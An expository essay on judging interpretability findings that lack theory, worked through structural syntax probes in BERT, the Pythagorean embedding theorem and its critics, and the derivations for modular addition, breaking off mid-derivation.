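# When to trust interpretability findings that no theory explains

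## What an interpretability finding claims and what a derivation adds

Interpretability is the study of what information trained neural networks hold and how they turn an input into an output. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network but not its inner workings, so researchers have to work those out afterwards. They have reported finding trees, circles, circuits and directions with a recognisable meaning. A *finding* is a claim that a trained network contains a particular structure or computes something in a particular way.

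A few findings come with a *derivation*, a mathematical argument from stated assumptions about the data, the architecture or the training to the structure in the network. Most rest on observation and experiment alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this is a little odd, because a neural network is a mathematical object whose every number can be inspected, yet researchers study it much as naturalists study a complex system in the wild. But this is not unusual in science. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm began as regularities in measurements, and that deeper explanations came later. The delay is a problem for anyone who has to rely on a finding before it is explained.

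### Inside a network

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training starts from random weights, measures the error of the network's output on examples (the *loss*), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this step many times is called *gradient descent*. The formula works in layers, each taking the previous layer's result as its input. The numbers a layer produces for a given input form a vector called the *activation*, which is a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

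Many current findings concern transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each, its *embedding*. From there every layer adds to the vector. In the notation-free version of the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

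An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text. At the word "it", for example, a head might bring in information from the noun that "it" stands for. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Because the components only add their outputs, researchers can split the sum into what each component contributed.

Interpretability researchers have four main tools and units of description. A *probe* is a small model fitted to read a property off the activations, such as a classifier that predicts from the activation at a word whether the word is a noun or a verb. An *intervention* changes an activation or a component and measures the effect on the output, for example by setting one attention head's output to zero to see whether the network still completes a sentence correctly. A *circuit* is a subset of the components said to carry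 out a particular computation, such as a pair of attention heads that together find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a model trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It might rewrite the activation at "Paris" as a direction for cities plus a direction for France plus a small remainder. The dictionary is large because many researchers suspect *superposition*, in which a space holds more features than it has dimensions because the features' directions overlap.

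Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for something in the input, such as the presence of a curve. It is clearer to use *feature* only for the property of the input that the network represents, and to treat the direction as a hypothesis about how the network represents it.

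### Readable, used, necessary

Suppose researchers report that, in some language model, the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order. This could mean any of three things.

It could mean that the circle is *readable*, meaning that someone with access to the activations can recover it. A probe or a plot is enough to show this, but the claim is weaker than it sounds. A probe may succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe may compute the property itself or fit noise. The information may also be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses. They make an exception for detection, where a readable warning sign can be useful even if it plays no part in the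 computation.

It could mean that the network *uses* the circle. To show this, researchers have to intervene, for example by turning the activation for Monday one seventh of the way round the ring and checking whether the network now answers questions about Monday as though they were about Tuesday. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, call a pattern of activations a representation only if it carries information about the property, the network performs worse when that information is removed, and an intervention can make the network mistake one case for another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that some information probes can read has no effect on what the network does, and that probes can read almost nothing from some activations that do have an effect.

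Interventions also have limits. If turning the ring changes the answer, the ring can affect the answer, but other structures may affect it too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists mistaking "a circuit" for "the circuit" among the field's common errors. Adding a direction to an activation can also change the output through a path that the network does not ordinarily use. If deleting a structure has no effect, the network may still have been using it, since a backup may have taken over.

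Finally, it could mean that the circle is *necessary*, so that any network with this architecture, trained this way on data like these, must have one. This is a claim about a whole class of networks, including those that nobody has trained yet. The word also has a narrower use in the literature. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a component is necessary for a behaviour when removing it reliably damages that behaviour. That is a claim about a component of one network, so it belongs with claims about use.

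Only a claim that networks must have a certain structure needs a derivation. If a hundred networks represent the days of the week as a circle, that is a good reason to expect the next one to do so, and for many purposes that expectation is enough. Showing that it must do so requires an argument from something all the networks share. Even then, the derivation does not show that a particular network uses the structure. The network may break one of the assumptions, or it may contain the circle but answer questions about weekdays by other means.

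Papers often leave it unclear which of these claims they are making. Joshi and colleagues sorted 186 claims from 50 papers by the kind of causal evidence behind them, and judged that readers could take roughly half as stronger than the method supports. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad results. Verbs like "encodes" and "computes" cause much of the ambiguity because they can describe the result of either a probe or an intervention.

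### Four kinds of derivation

The claim that "there is a theory behind it" is nearly as ambiguous. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) separates the question of what a network can represent, which arises before any training, from that of what training selects. Some derivations of structure address the first question and others the second, and it is useful to distinguish four kinds.

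An *existence result* proves that a structure is possible. It assumes an architecture, or sometimes only a space of a certain dimension, and exhibits weights or vectors that have the structure. For example, one theorem shows that the nodes of any tree can be placed in space so that squared distances equal path lengths along the tree. For a network that nobody has examined, an existence result shows only that the stated assumptions don't rule the structure out. Training may never produce it. *Mind The Gap* (2025) discusses neural compilation, a technique that writes an algorithm directly into a network's weights and so proves by construction that a good solution exists; conventional training fails to find such solutions even for fairly simple problems. The compiled solutions are sparse, while learned ones are often dense, so a researcher who looked for the compiled structure in a trained network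 could easily be looking for the wrong thing.

An *optimality result* proves that the best solution of a stated training objective has the structure. It assumes the exact objective, including any penalty terms, and usually an idealised description of the data or the network. A standard example is neural collapse, which occurs in networks that sort inputs into classes. Late in training, the last hidden layer's activations cluster tightly around one mean per class, and the means are equally far apart, so three of them form an equilateral triangle. Simon and colleagues describe later work that derives this arrangement as the energy-minimising one for cross-entropy, a common loss, with a small penalty on large weights. Some derivations for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, are also optimality results. Such a result gives reason to expect the structure in an unexamined network if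 its training used that objective and came close to the optimum, but it does not prove that training comes close. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) criticises earlier work for characterising the best solutions for a multi-layer transformer without proving that any gradient-based method reaches them.

A *training-dynamics result* closes that gap by proving that gradient-based training leads to the structure from stated starting conditions. The proof usually requires heavy simplification. The classic case is deep linear networks, in which every layer is a plain matrix multiplication. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the starting weights line up with the task and the training steps are infinitely small, the equations separate and can be solved exactly. The network then learns the components of the relation between input and output one after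 another, strongest first. Starting conditions can change how a network learns. In the theory of infinitely wide networks that Simon and colleagues review, the scale of the final layer's starting weights determines whether the internal activations change appreciably during training or stay almost where they began. A training-dynamics result predicts the structure of any unexamined network that meets its conditions. Large language models do not meet the conditions of most such theorems, so for them the prediction is a well-motivated hypothesis.

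A *data-statistics result* proves that regularities in the training data determine the structure the network learns. If the frequency with which two weekday names occur together depends only on how many days apart they are, then the statistics have the symmetry of a ring, and embeddings built from them have it too. The assumptions are that the regularity holds in the training text and that these statistics, rather than something else in the data, drive the learning. Where both hold, the conclusion applies more broadly than those of the other kinds of result, because one can measure the text and predict a network's geometry before training it, and because different architectures trained on the same text should agree. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that similarities between separately trained networks may come from shared structure in data, though they list the extent of the similarity,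 and how to measure it, as open problems. In practice the kinds overlap, since deriving the weights from the data usually also takes an optimality or training-dynamics argument.

A derivation raises confidence only if it is correct, and a reader can sometimes check this by trying the simplest case. In *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to show that transformers can represent a simple function that gradient methods cannot teach them. The function returns the majority value among *k* hidden positions in a string of +1s and −1s. They claim that for any differentiable model, the mean squared error stays close to 1, which is the error of a model that always answers zero. This cannot be right as stated, because each hidden position has a small correlation with the answer, about √(2/(π*k*)), and an ordinary linear model trained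 by gradient descent can add these up to reach an error of about 1 − 2/π, or 0.36. The difference between representing and learning is real, but this theorem does not establish it.

### What to ask, and in what order

We can compare findings that have derivations with findings that don't by asking three questions. Does the finding *replicate*, meaning that the same structure appears in networks of the same kind trained from new random weights? Does it *transfer* to larger or differently trained models? Can it support a safety claim, such as the claim that a monitor reading a model's activations will catch deception? We would expect a derivation to help with all three, since it shows what the structure depends on and therefore when it should disappear. Whether derivations have helped is an empirical question, and the answer may differ across the three.

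For a single finding, it saves work to go from the cheap checks to the expensive ones, and to stop when one fails.

1. **Pin down the claim.** Name the structure, the networks and the inputs, and decide whether the claim is that the structure is readable, used or necessary. If the paper's wording leaves this open, go by the method: a probe alone supports "readable" and nothing more.
2. **Look for a null model**, a comparison case in which the learned structure should be absent, such as the same network with random weights. If the structure appears there too, training did not put it there, and a theorem will not rescue the finding.
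3. **For a claim of use, look for interventions.** They should come with controls, and they should work on inputs other than the ones that led the researchers to the structure.
4. **Ask about replication.** One trained network is a sample of one, however many prompts the researchers ran through it.
5. **If there is a derivation, identify its kind and list its assumptions.** Zhao's habit of recording what a theory controls, under which conditions, and what it leaves out is a good one to copy. Then see which assumptions the real network meets, and whether the derivation predicts anything that its authors had not already seen.
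6. **Ask about transfer** to the model that the decision concerns, which is seldom the model in the paper.
7. **Only then weigh the safety claim.** Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Crude steering can tolerate a rough account of the mechanism, whereas a guarantee about a model's behaviour needs a far more exact one.

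## What the theorem about syntax trees in BERT proves

When a finding comes with a theorem, the first thing to check is what the theorem assumes and concludes, because the rest of the paper may lead a reader to expect more. A good case to practice on is the theorem about syntax trees in BERT, a transformer that Google researchers released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. The proofs are short enough to follow by hand and they solve a real puzzle, but they don't show that training had to produce the trees.

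### The structural probe

Linguists describe the grammar of a sentence with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "the cat chased mice", both "cat" and "mice" depend on "chased", and "the" depends on "cat". The tree distance between two words is the number of links between them, so the distance between "the" and "mice" is three. BERT never receives such trees in training. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether its activations contain them anyway.

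Their *structural probe* is a single matrix B, chosen so that for every pair of words i and j in a sentence

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

Here hᵢ is the activation at word i, d(i, j) is the tree distance, and the double bars denote straight-line length. B must be the same for all sentences. Hewitt and Manning fitted it on the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated newspaper sentences, by minimising the average absolute difference between the two sides. For each new sentence, they joined the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted how many of the true links it contained. They also computed the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

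| Vectors given to the probe | True links recovered | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same, averaged over nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| The same, passed through a layer with random weights | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
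| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

ELMo is an older language model that is not a transformer. The baseline that links every word to its neighbour recovers almost half of the tree, because so many English dependencies are between adjacent words. The strongest baseline is the layer with random weights. It is a null model for ELMo because it is the same size as ELMo's trained layer, so training accounts for about 17 points of ELMo's score. The comparison does not include an untrained BERT.

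The probe also needed few dimensions. BERT's activations have 768 or 1,024, but letting B keep more than 64 or 128 didn't improve the results. A second probe used the squared length of a word's transformed vector to predict the word's depth in the tree, measured in links from the root. It identified the root correctly in 90% of sentences at layer 16 of BERT-large. These results show that the tree can be read from BERT's activations, which is as much as a probe can establish, as Hewitt acknowledges in Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*.

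Squared distance in space consistently matched distance in the tree better than plain distance did. This was surprising, partly because squared distance isn't a proper distance, since it can make a detour shorter than the direct route. Hewitt and Manning suspected that the reason it worked better might be how the probe trains, but they left the question open.

### Why the distances are squared

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) first shows that straight-line distance cannot match tree distance exactly once a tree branches. In "the cat chased mice yesterday", the words "cat", "mice" and "yesterday" are each one link from "chased" and two links from each other. If straight-line distances equalled these numbers, "chased" would lie exactly halfway between "cat" and "mice", and also exactly halfway between "cat" and "yesterday". Then "mice" and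 "yesterday" would both be the point directly opposite "cat", and so the same point, although they should be two apart. Every branching tree contains this pattern, so only chains have an *isometric* embedding in Euclidean space, meaning one that preserves all distances exactly.

With squared distance the difficulty disappears. Give every link in the tree a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others, and a length of one. Put the root at the origin, and find each word's position by walking from the root to the word and adding up the links on the way. The shorter sentence "the cat chased mice" has three links and needs three dimensions:

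- chased: (0, 0, 0)
- cat: (1, 0, 0)
- mice: (0, 1, 0)
- the: (1, 0, 1)

The difference between "the" and "mice" is (1, −1, 1), whose squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the same as their distance in the tree. This tree is a chain, so plain distance would also have worked, but the recipe works for any tree. Adding "yesterday", for example, would add a fourth direction. A path of m links consists of m perpendicular steps of length one, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between its ends is m. Coenen and colleagues call this a *Pythagorean embedding* and prove that every tree with n nodes has one in n − 1 dimensions.

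Each tree also has only one such shape. In a companion article for PAIR, Google's People + AI Research group, the same researchers point out that any two Pythagorean embeddings of a tree have the same distances between all pairs of points. The two must therefore be identical apart from rotation, reflection and shifting. If the squared-distance law held exactly in BERT, every link would have length one and be perpendicular to every other link, which would fully determine how the words are arranged relative to one another.

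Coenen and colleagues define a power-p embedding as one in which distance raised to the power p equals tree distance. Two is the smallest power that works for every tree, and the easiest to picture, but not the only one. They prove that for any p below 2, some trees have no such embedding. Suppose a word has k dependents. Each must lie one unit away from it, and any two of them must lie 2^(1/p) apart. For p below 2, this means that their directions differ by more than a right angle, and for any given p only a limited number of directions can all be that far apart. Among k vectors of length one, some pair is always at most √(2 + 2/(k − 1)) apart, and this limit falls towards √2 as k grows. With p = 1.5, a word with five dependents is already impossible. Powers above 2 always work, by a theorem that Isaac Schoenberg proved in 1937, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple way to describe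 the resulting shapes.

### What the proofs leave open

The main theorem is an existence result. Its proof uses no facts about BERT, English or gradient descent, so it applies equally to a family tree or the folders on a computer. It supports the conditional claim that if squared distances match the tree, the words have this shape. The evidence that the distances match comes from Hewitt and Manning's measurements. Coenen and colleagues describe their result as a mathematical justification for the embedding that Hewitt and Manning found, which a reader could mistake for a proof that training must produce it.

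The theorem also deals with only one tree at a time. It guarantees that any single sentence's tree has a Pythagorean embedding, but it doesn't explain why one matrix recovers most of the tree in thousands of sentences it was not fitted on, which is the remarkable part of the finding.

The proofs do explain why plain distance did worse. A probe that uses plain distance can't perfectly fit a sentence whose syntax tree branches, whatever network it reads from, so part of the puzzle isn't specific to BERT.

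A further result is a little closer to something a network might do, because it doesn't require choosing perpendicular directions in advance. Each word sits at its parent's position plus a random vector. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular and, with suitable scaling, have nearly equal lengths, so the embedding is approximately Pythagorean. If the random vectors are Gaussian with an average squared length of one, the squared distance between words m links apart averages m, with a standard deviation of m√(2/D) in D dimensions. (The published statement of the theorem misprints this formula, but the version here follows from the argument given for it.) The typical error is about 4% in 1,024 dimensions and about 18% in 64.

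This *random branching* needs only local information. The companion article describes a process that starts from random positions and repeatedly moves each word towards its parent's position plus the word's own fixed vector. A network that built its activations in a similar way would follow the squared-distance law even if training did not favour that law in particular. This explanation is attractive because it assumes so little, but it is still a hypothesis about BERT. To confirm it, someone would have to show that the layers place words relative to their parents, or that training leads them to do so.

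The measurements also differ systematically from both idealised pictures. Under either picture, links of every grammatical type have an average squared length of one. Coenen and colleagues found averages from about 1.2, for verb particles ("shut *down*") and adverbial clauses, to about 2.5, for fixed multi-word expressions, passive auxiliaries ("*was* seen") and clauses set side by side. Prepositions were unexpectedly close to words they relate to, as in "part of" and "same as". If the deviations were only noise from random branching, they would average out within each type.

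The researchers suggest that BERT may represent a tree whose links have different lengths, or that the differences may reflect something other than grammar, such as how far apart the words are in the sentence. The first explanation fits the mathematics, since the theorem extends to trees with links of any positive length. But this extension makes the theory harder to refute, because the measured link lengths can no longer count against it. The only remaining test is whether squared distances add up along a path.

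### Probes that fit better

If a different geometry fits the activations better, the squared-distance law is only an approximation, and so is the shape that follows from it. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) replaced flat space with hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes grows with depth in a branching tree. At layer 16 of BERT-large, the hyperbolic probe recovered 85.9% of links, against 81.7% for the flat one, and it gained most on long sentences and long links. It did no better than the flat probe on ELMo's context-free word vectors or on simple word order, which suggests that its advantage on BERT doesn't come from the probe parsing sentences by itself. However, the paper used only those two baselines and left out the layer with random weights, which had been the hardest baseline for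 Hewitt and Manning to beat. The hyperbolic probe also still matches squared distance to tree distance, though in a curved space.

A second rival keeps the number of parameters the same but measures distance with a radial-basis function, which is sensitive to differences between nearby points but hardly at all to those between distant ones. White, Pimentel and colleagues tried it in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) on a multilingual BERT in Basque, English, Finnish, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. It recovered more links than the linear probe in all six languages, rising from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil and from 58.0% to 62.8% in English. Yet the rank correlation with tree distance improved in three languages and fell in three, because the function has a ceiling and can't keep growing with distance in the tree. It finds neighbours well but is poor at representing the whole tree, which is what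 the theorem is about. White and colleagues also write the linear probe with plain rather than squared distance. If they ran it that way, their baseline was weaker than the original probe.

White and colleagues also criticize the Pythagorean account more broadly for treating the activations as a set of points and ignoring the parts of BERT that take them as input. The radial-basis function resembles the formula attention heads use to compare words, so its better fit may show which form of the tree the later layers can use. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it tests only whether the tree can be read from the activations.

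### Whether the probe finds grammar

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. A *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On ELMo activations, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. The control for dependency links attached each word at random to itself or to the first or last word of the sentence. A small network did slightly better on this control (93.0%) than on the real task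 (92.3%).

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes in 2026, but the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks nothing like language, because "love" would always be a noun or always be a verb, and the best solution is pure memorisation. White and colleagues note that selectivity does not apply to the structural probe, because control tasks assign labels to single words and the structural probe reconstructs whole sentences. The main evidence that the structural probe does not do the parsing itself is therefore its simplicity and its low scores on the baselines.

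Even a probe that does not memorise may rely on meaning. Anyone who sees "cat", "chased" and "mice" can guess how they connect without much grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the real ones but the grammar stayed the same. The structural probe's correlation with tree distance fell for all three models they tried. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell slightly below a baseline that links neighbouring words. A related probe's share of correct links fell by 15.4 percentage points on average, although BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline without context. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that these probes don't separate grammar from meaning, so their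 scores can't show how much grammar a model has learned. They do not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, since the scores may have fallen because the probes were never trained on invented words.

Later work found a stronger bias towards nearby words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural probes on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B with sentences built to vary one property at a time. Moving a verb three words away from its subject lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to attach the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". How predictable the words were made little difference. This seems to conflict with the test on invented words, though an unexpected word is still familiar and has a known part of speech. Overall, the probes remained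 far more accurate than the baselines.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored 42 types of dependency separately in five models. In BERT-base, the usual distance between the linked words and the variety of words at the head of the link accounted for about 74% of the variation, and the other four models showed the same pattern. Neither factor would matter in an exact Pythagorean embedding, because every link would have the same length. The results also complicate the earlier measurements of link length, because passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions, which had the longest links in BERT-large, are among the types that the probe recovers best.

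### Whether the network uses the tree

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used syntax probes to change how BERT processed ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If the woman saw both, the missing word is "were"; if "the dog" begins a new clause, it is "was". They gradually adjusted BERT's activations until the probe's output matched one tree or the other, then ran the remaining layers on the result. Edits using distance probes shifted BERT's word predictions toward those that fit the new tree. Edits using the depth probe did not do so consistently, and a BERT model that other researchers had trained further to answer questions showed no such effect.

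The positive result is the best evidence here that BERT uses something like tree distance. The negative one is harder to interpret, because the later layers may have used a second copy of the grammatical information that the edits left untouched. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) proposes hiding a random part of the activation from the probe at every training step. The probe then has to learn every place that holds the information, so edits made through it reach every copy.

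A high probe score is a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar, and it is no substitute for testing the model's behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), including Manning, fitted three kinds of syntax probe to 32 models and compared the scores with how well each model gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than closely matched ungrammatical ones. Across models, the structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They also checked whether the probe found the link that matters most in each sentence pair, such as the one from subject to verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. The probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40 to 60% of the time. The models may still use a tree that these probes read badly.

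### Other languages and newer models

Probes seem able to read syntax from models other than BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review that covers 147 studies using probes, found no significant difference in accuracy between models that read only from left to right, as most chatbots do, and models like BERT that see the whole sentence. Accuracy was higher for well-supported languages. A left-to-right model cannot have the full tree while the sentence is unfinished, so *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022) uses probes designed for partial trees.

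Similar methods also find trees that have nothing to do with grammar. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) asked models with up to 14 billion parameters to find paths through small trees described in the prompt, and recovered the distances between nodes from the activations. In a chat model solving school mathematics problems, where the tree consisted of reasoning steps, the distances were much harder to recover. Deleting the directions the probe found still lowered accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 6.2 for random directions. In a reasoning model the gap was much smaller, 5.5 points compared with 2.7. The probe uses plain distance, so its success isn't evidence for the squared-distance law.

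Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, question the annotated tree. They measured the probe's distance between the subject and verb of a subordinate clause, in sentences where the annotated tree distance between the two words is constant. In all 13 models they tested, the words were closer than in a baseline condition when the verb was finite, as in "that she left", and further apart when it was an infinitive, as in "her to leave". A rival grammatical theory, which divides sentences into units called phases, can account for the reversal. The theorem can't help decide between the two theories, because every tree has a Pythagorean embedding.

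## How far the derivations for modular addition reach

For small networks that learn modular addition, researchers have proved which network is best by a stated measure and part of how training reaches it. This goes further than the theorem about syntax trees, which shows only that a structure is possible. Few findings in interpretability have as much theory behind them as modular addition does, so it gives a fair idea of how much theory can settle.

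In addition modulo p = 23, 17 plus 11 is 5, because the ordinary sum is 28 and subtracting 23 leaves 5. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 17 comes after 16, and has to pick the right answer from p candidates.

### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo p = 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network adds.

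It places the numbers around a circle, so that adding becomes turning. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. At frequency 1 the numbers go round once in their usual order, and at frequency 5 they go round five times. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using two school identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

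It then gives each candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

For 17 + 11 with p = 23 and frequency 1, the angles are 266.1° and 172.2°. They add up to 438.3°, which is 78.3° after a full turn, and that is where 5 sits. The first identity gives (−0.068)(−0.991) − (−0.998)(0.136) = 0.203, the cosine of 78.3°. But 4 and 6 are right next to 5 on this circle and score 0.96, so a little noise could tip the choice. Other frequencies put different numbers next to 5, and adding up the scores separates them. Here are the scores of some candidates at frequencies 1, 5 and 8, picked for illustration:

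| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Frequency 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.20 | −0.58 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.68 | −0.58 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.85 | −0.07 | 0.99 |
| 12 | −0.33 | −0.99 | −0.92 | −2.24 |
| 14 | −0.78 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 and its mirror image 2, which each score 1.07, while the right answer, 5, scores 3. With all 11 possible frequencies, 5 would score 11 and every other candidate would score exactly −0.5.

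The evidence that the transformer works this way is unusually complete. Of the 56 possible frequencies, its embeddings contain only six to any significant extent, and the later layers use five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs over all pairs and candidates. Inside the MLP, 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a formula with a single frequency. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

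Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks trained from different random weights. All four used the same algorithm, with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks.

### Why the best network uses single frequencies

Many networks could add correctly without using cosines. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explain why training might favor networks that use them. Their explanation is based on the *margin*, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer, at the pair of inputs where this gap is smallest. Larger weights would inflate the margin, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size.

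Any network with the largest possible margin provably has three properties. Each neuron's weights from the two inputs and to the answers are cosine waves at a single frequency. The phases (shifts) of the two input waves add up to the phase of the output wave. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

Each neuron in their network uses a single frequency because splitting its weight across several would reduce its contribution to the margin. A neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b, squares the sum, and passes the result to the answers through its output weights. Averaged over all pairs, its contribution to the margin is a sum with one term per frequency. Each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the two sets of input weights and in the output weights. If a neuron splits its weight equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor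 of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products together come to only 71% of what one frequency would give. The network as a whole uses every frequency because all wrong answers then score equally badly, as in the example with 11 frequencies, and the margin depends on the worst case.

This optimality result depends on narrow assumptions. The network has one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron squares its summed input, whereas neurons in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The training data contain all p² pairs. The network must have at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113.

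The measure of weight size is also unusual. Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, adds up the squares of the weights. Morwani and colleagues instead cube the length of each neuron's weight vector and add up the results. Cubing suits a neuron whose output grows eightfold when its weights double, and it lets the proof treat neurons one at a time.

An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty on weights shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest possible margin. The theorem doesn't show that training finds these networks, but gradient descent came close in experiments with square activations and the cubic penalty, where almost all of each neuron's power was at one frequency. With ReLU and the ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency typically held about 90% of a neuron's power.

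Morwani and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of what Nanda and colleagues saw. It accounts for the single-frequency neurons, but the theorem's networks contain every frequency, while the transformers used only three to five of the 56. This does not refute the theorem, because the transformers fall outside its assumptions, but anyone who had applied it to them would have greatly overestimated the number of frequencies.

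### The order in which frequencies appear

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) derives the order of events in training for networks that start from very small weights. A description of the best solution does not include this order. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning its output is too weak to affect the result. Each dormant neuron turns towards the wave that best matches the remaining error. One group of neurons aligns with its wave first and grows quickly, which lowers the loss and removes that wave's frequency from the error. The other neurons then repeat the process on the remaining error, so the loss falls in steps.

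The order in which the network learns the waves depends on how the input encodes the numbers. Kunin and colleagues represent the number a by a fixed list of p values, shifted by a places. In their main experiment, with p = 20, the list was a mixture of three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them from strongest to weakest. The theory predicts this order because the pull on a dormant neuron grows with the cube of the wave's strength, so a wave half as strong pulls an eighth as hard.

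Most experiments use a simpler encoding called *one-hot*, in which each number has its own input slot. The list is then a single 1 followed by zeros, which contains all frequencies at equal strength. The theory therefore gives them no order, and cannot explain why one of the transformers learned frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and another learned 40, 44 and 53.

The proofs again assume squares and training on all pairs. They also describe an idealised procedure that alternates between the two phases. Kunin and colleagues prove that it matches gradient descent, but only for a much simpler type of network. For modular addition, they also assume that all the neurons of one frequency become active together. A simulation of the procedure closely followed the real training.

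### Competition inside each neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case that the theory of ordered steps leaves open, where inputs are one-hot and starting weights are random. Any random list of weights is a mixture of waves at all frequencies, so every neuron starts with some of each. The paper examines which frequency comes to dominate.

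For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights and β its size in the output weights. Let D be the gap between twice the input phase and the output phase. The doubling is there because squaring a wave doubles its phase, so the output weights have to match the doubled phase to make use of it. While all weights are small, training changes these quantities at the following rates:

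dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

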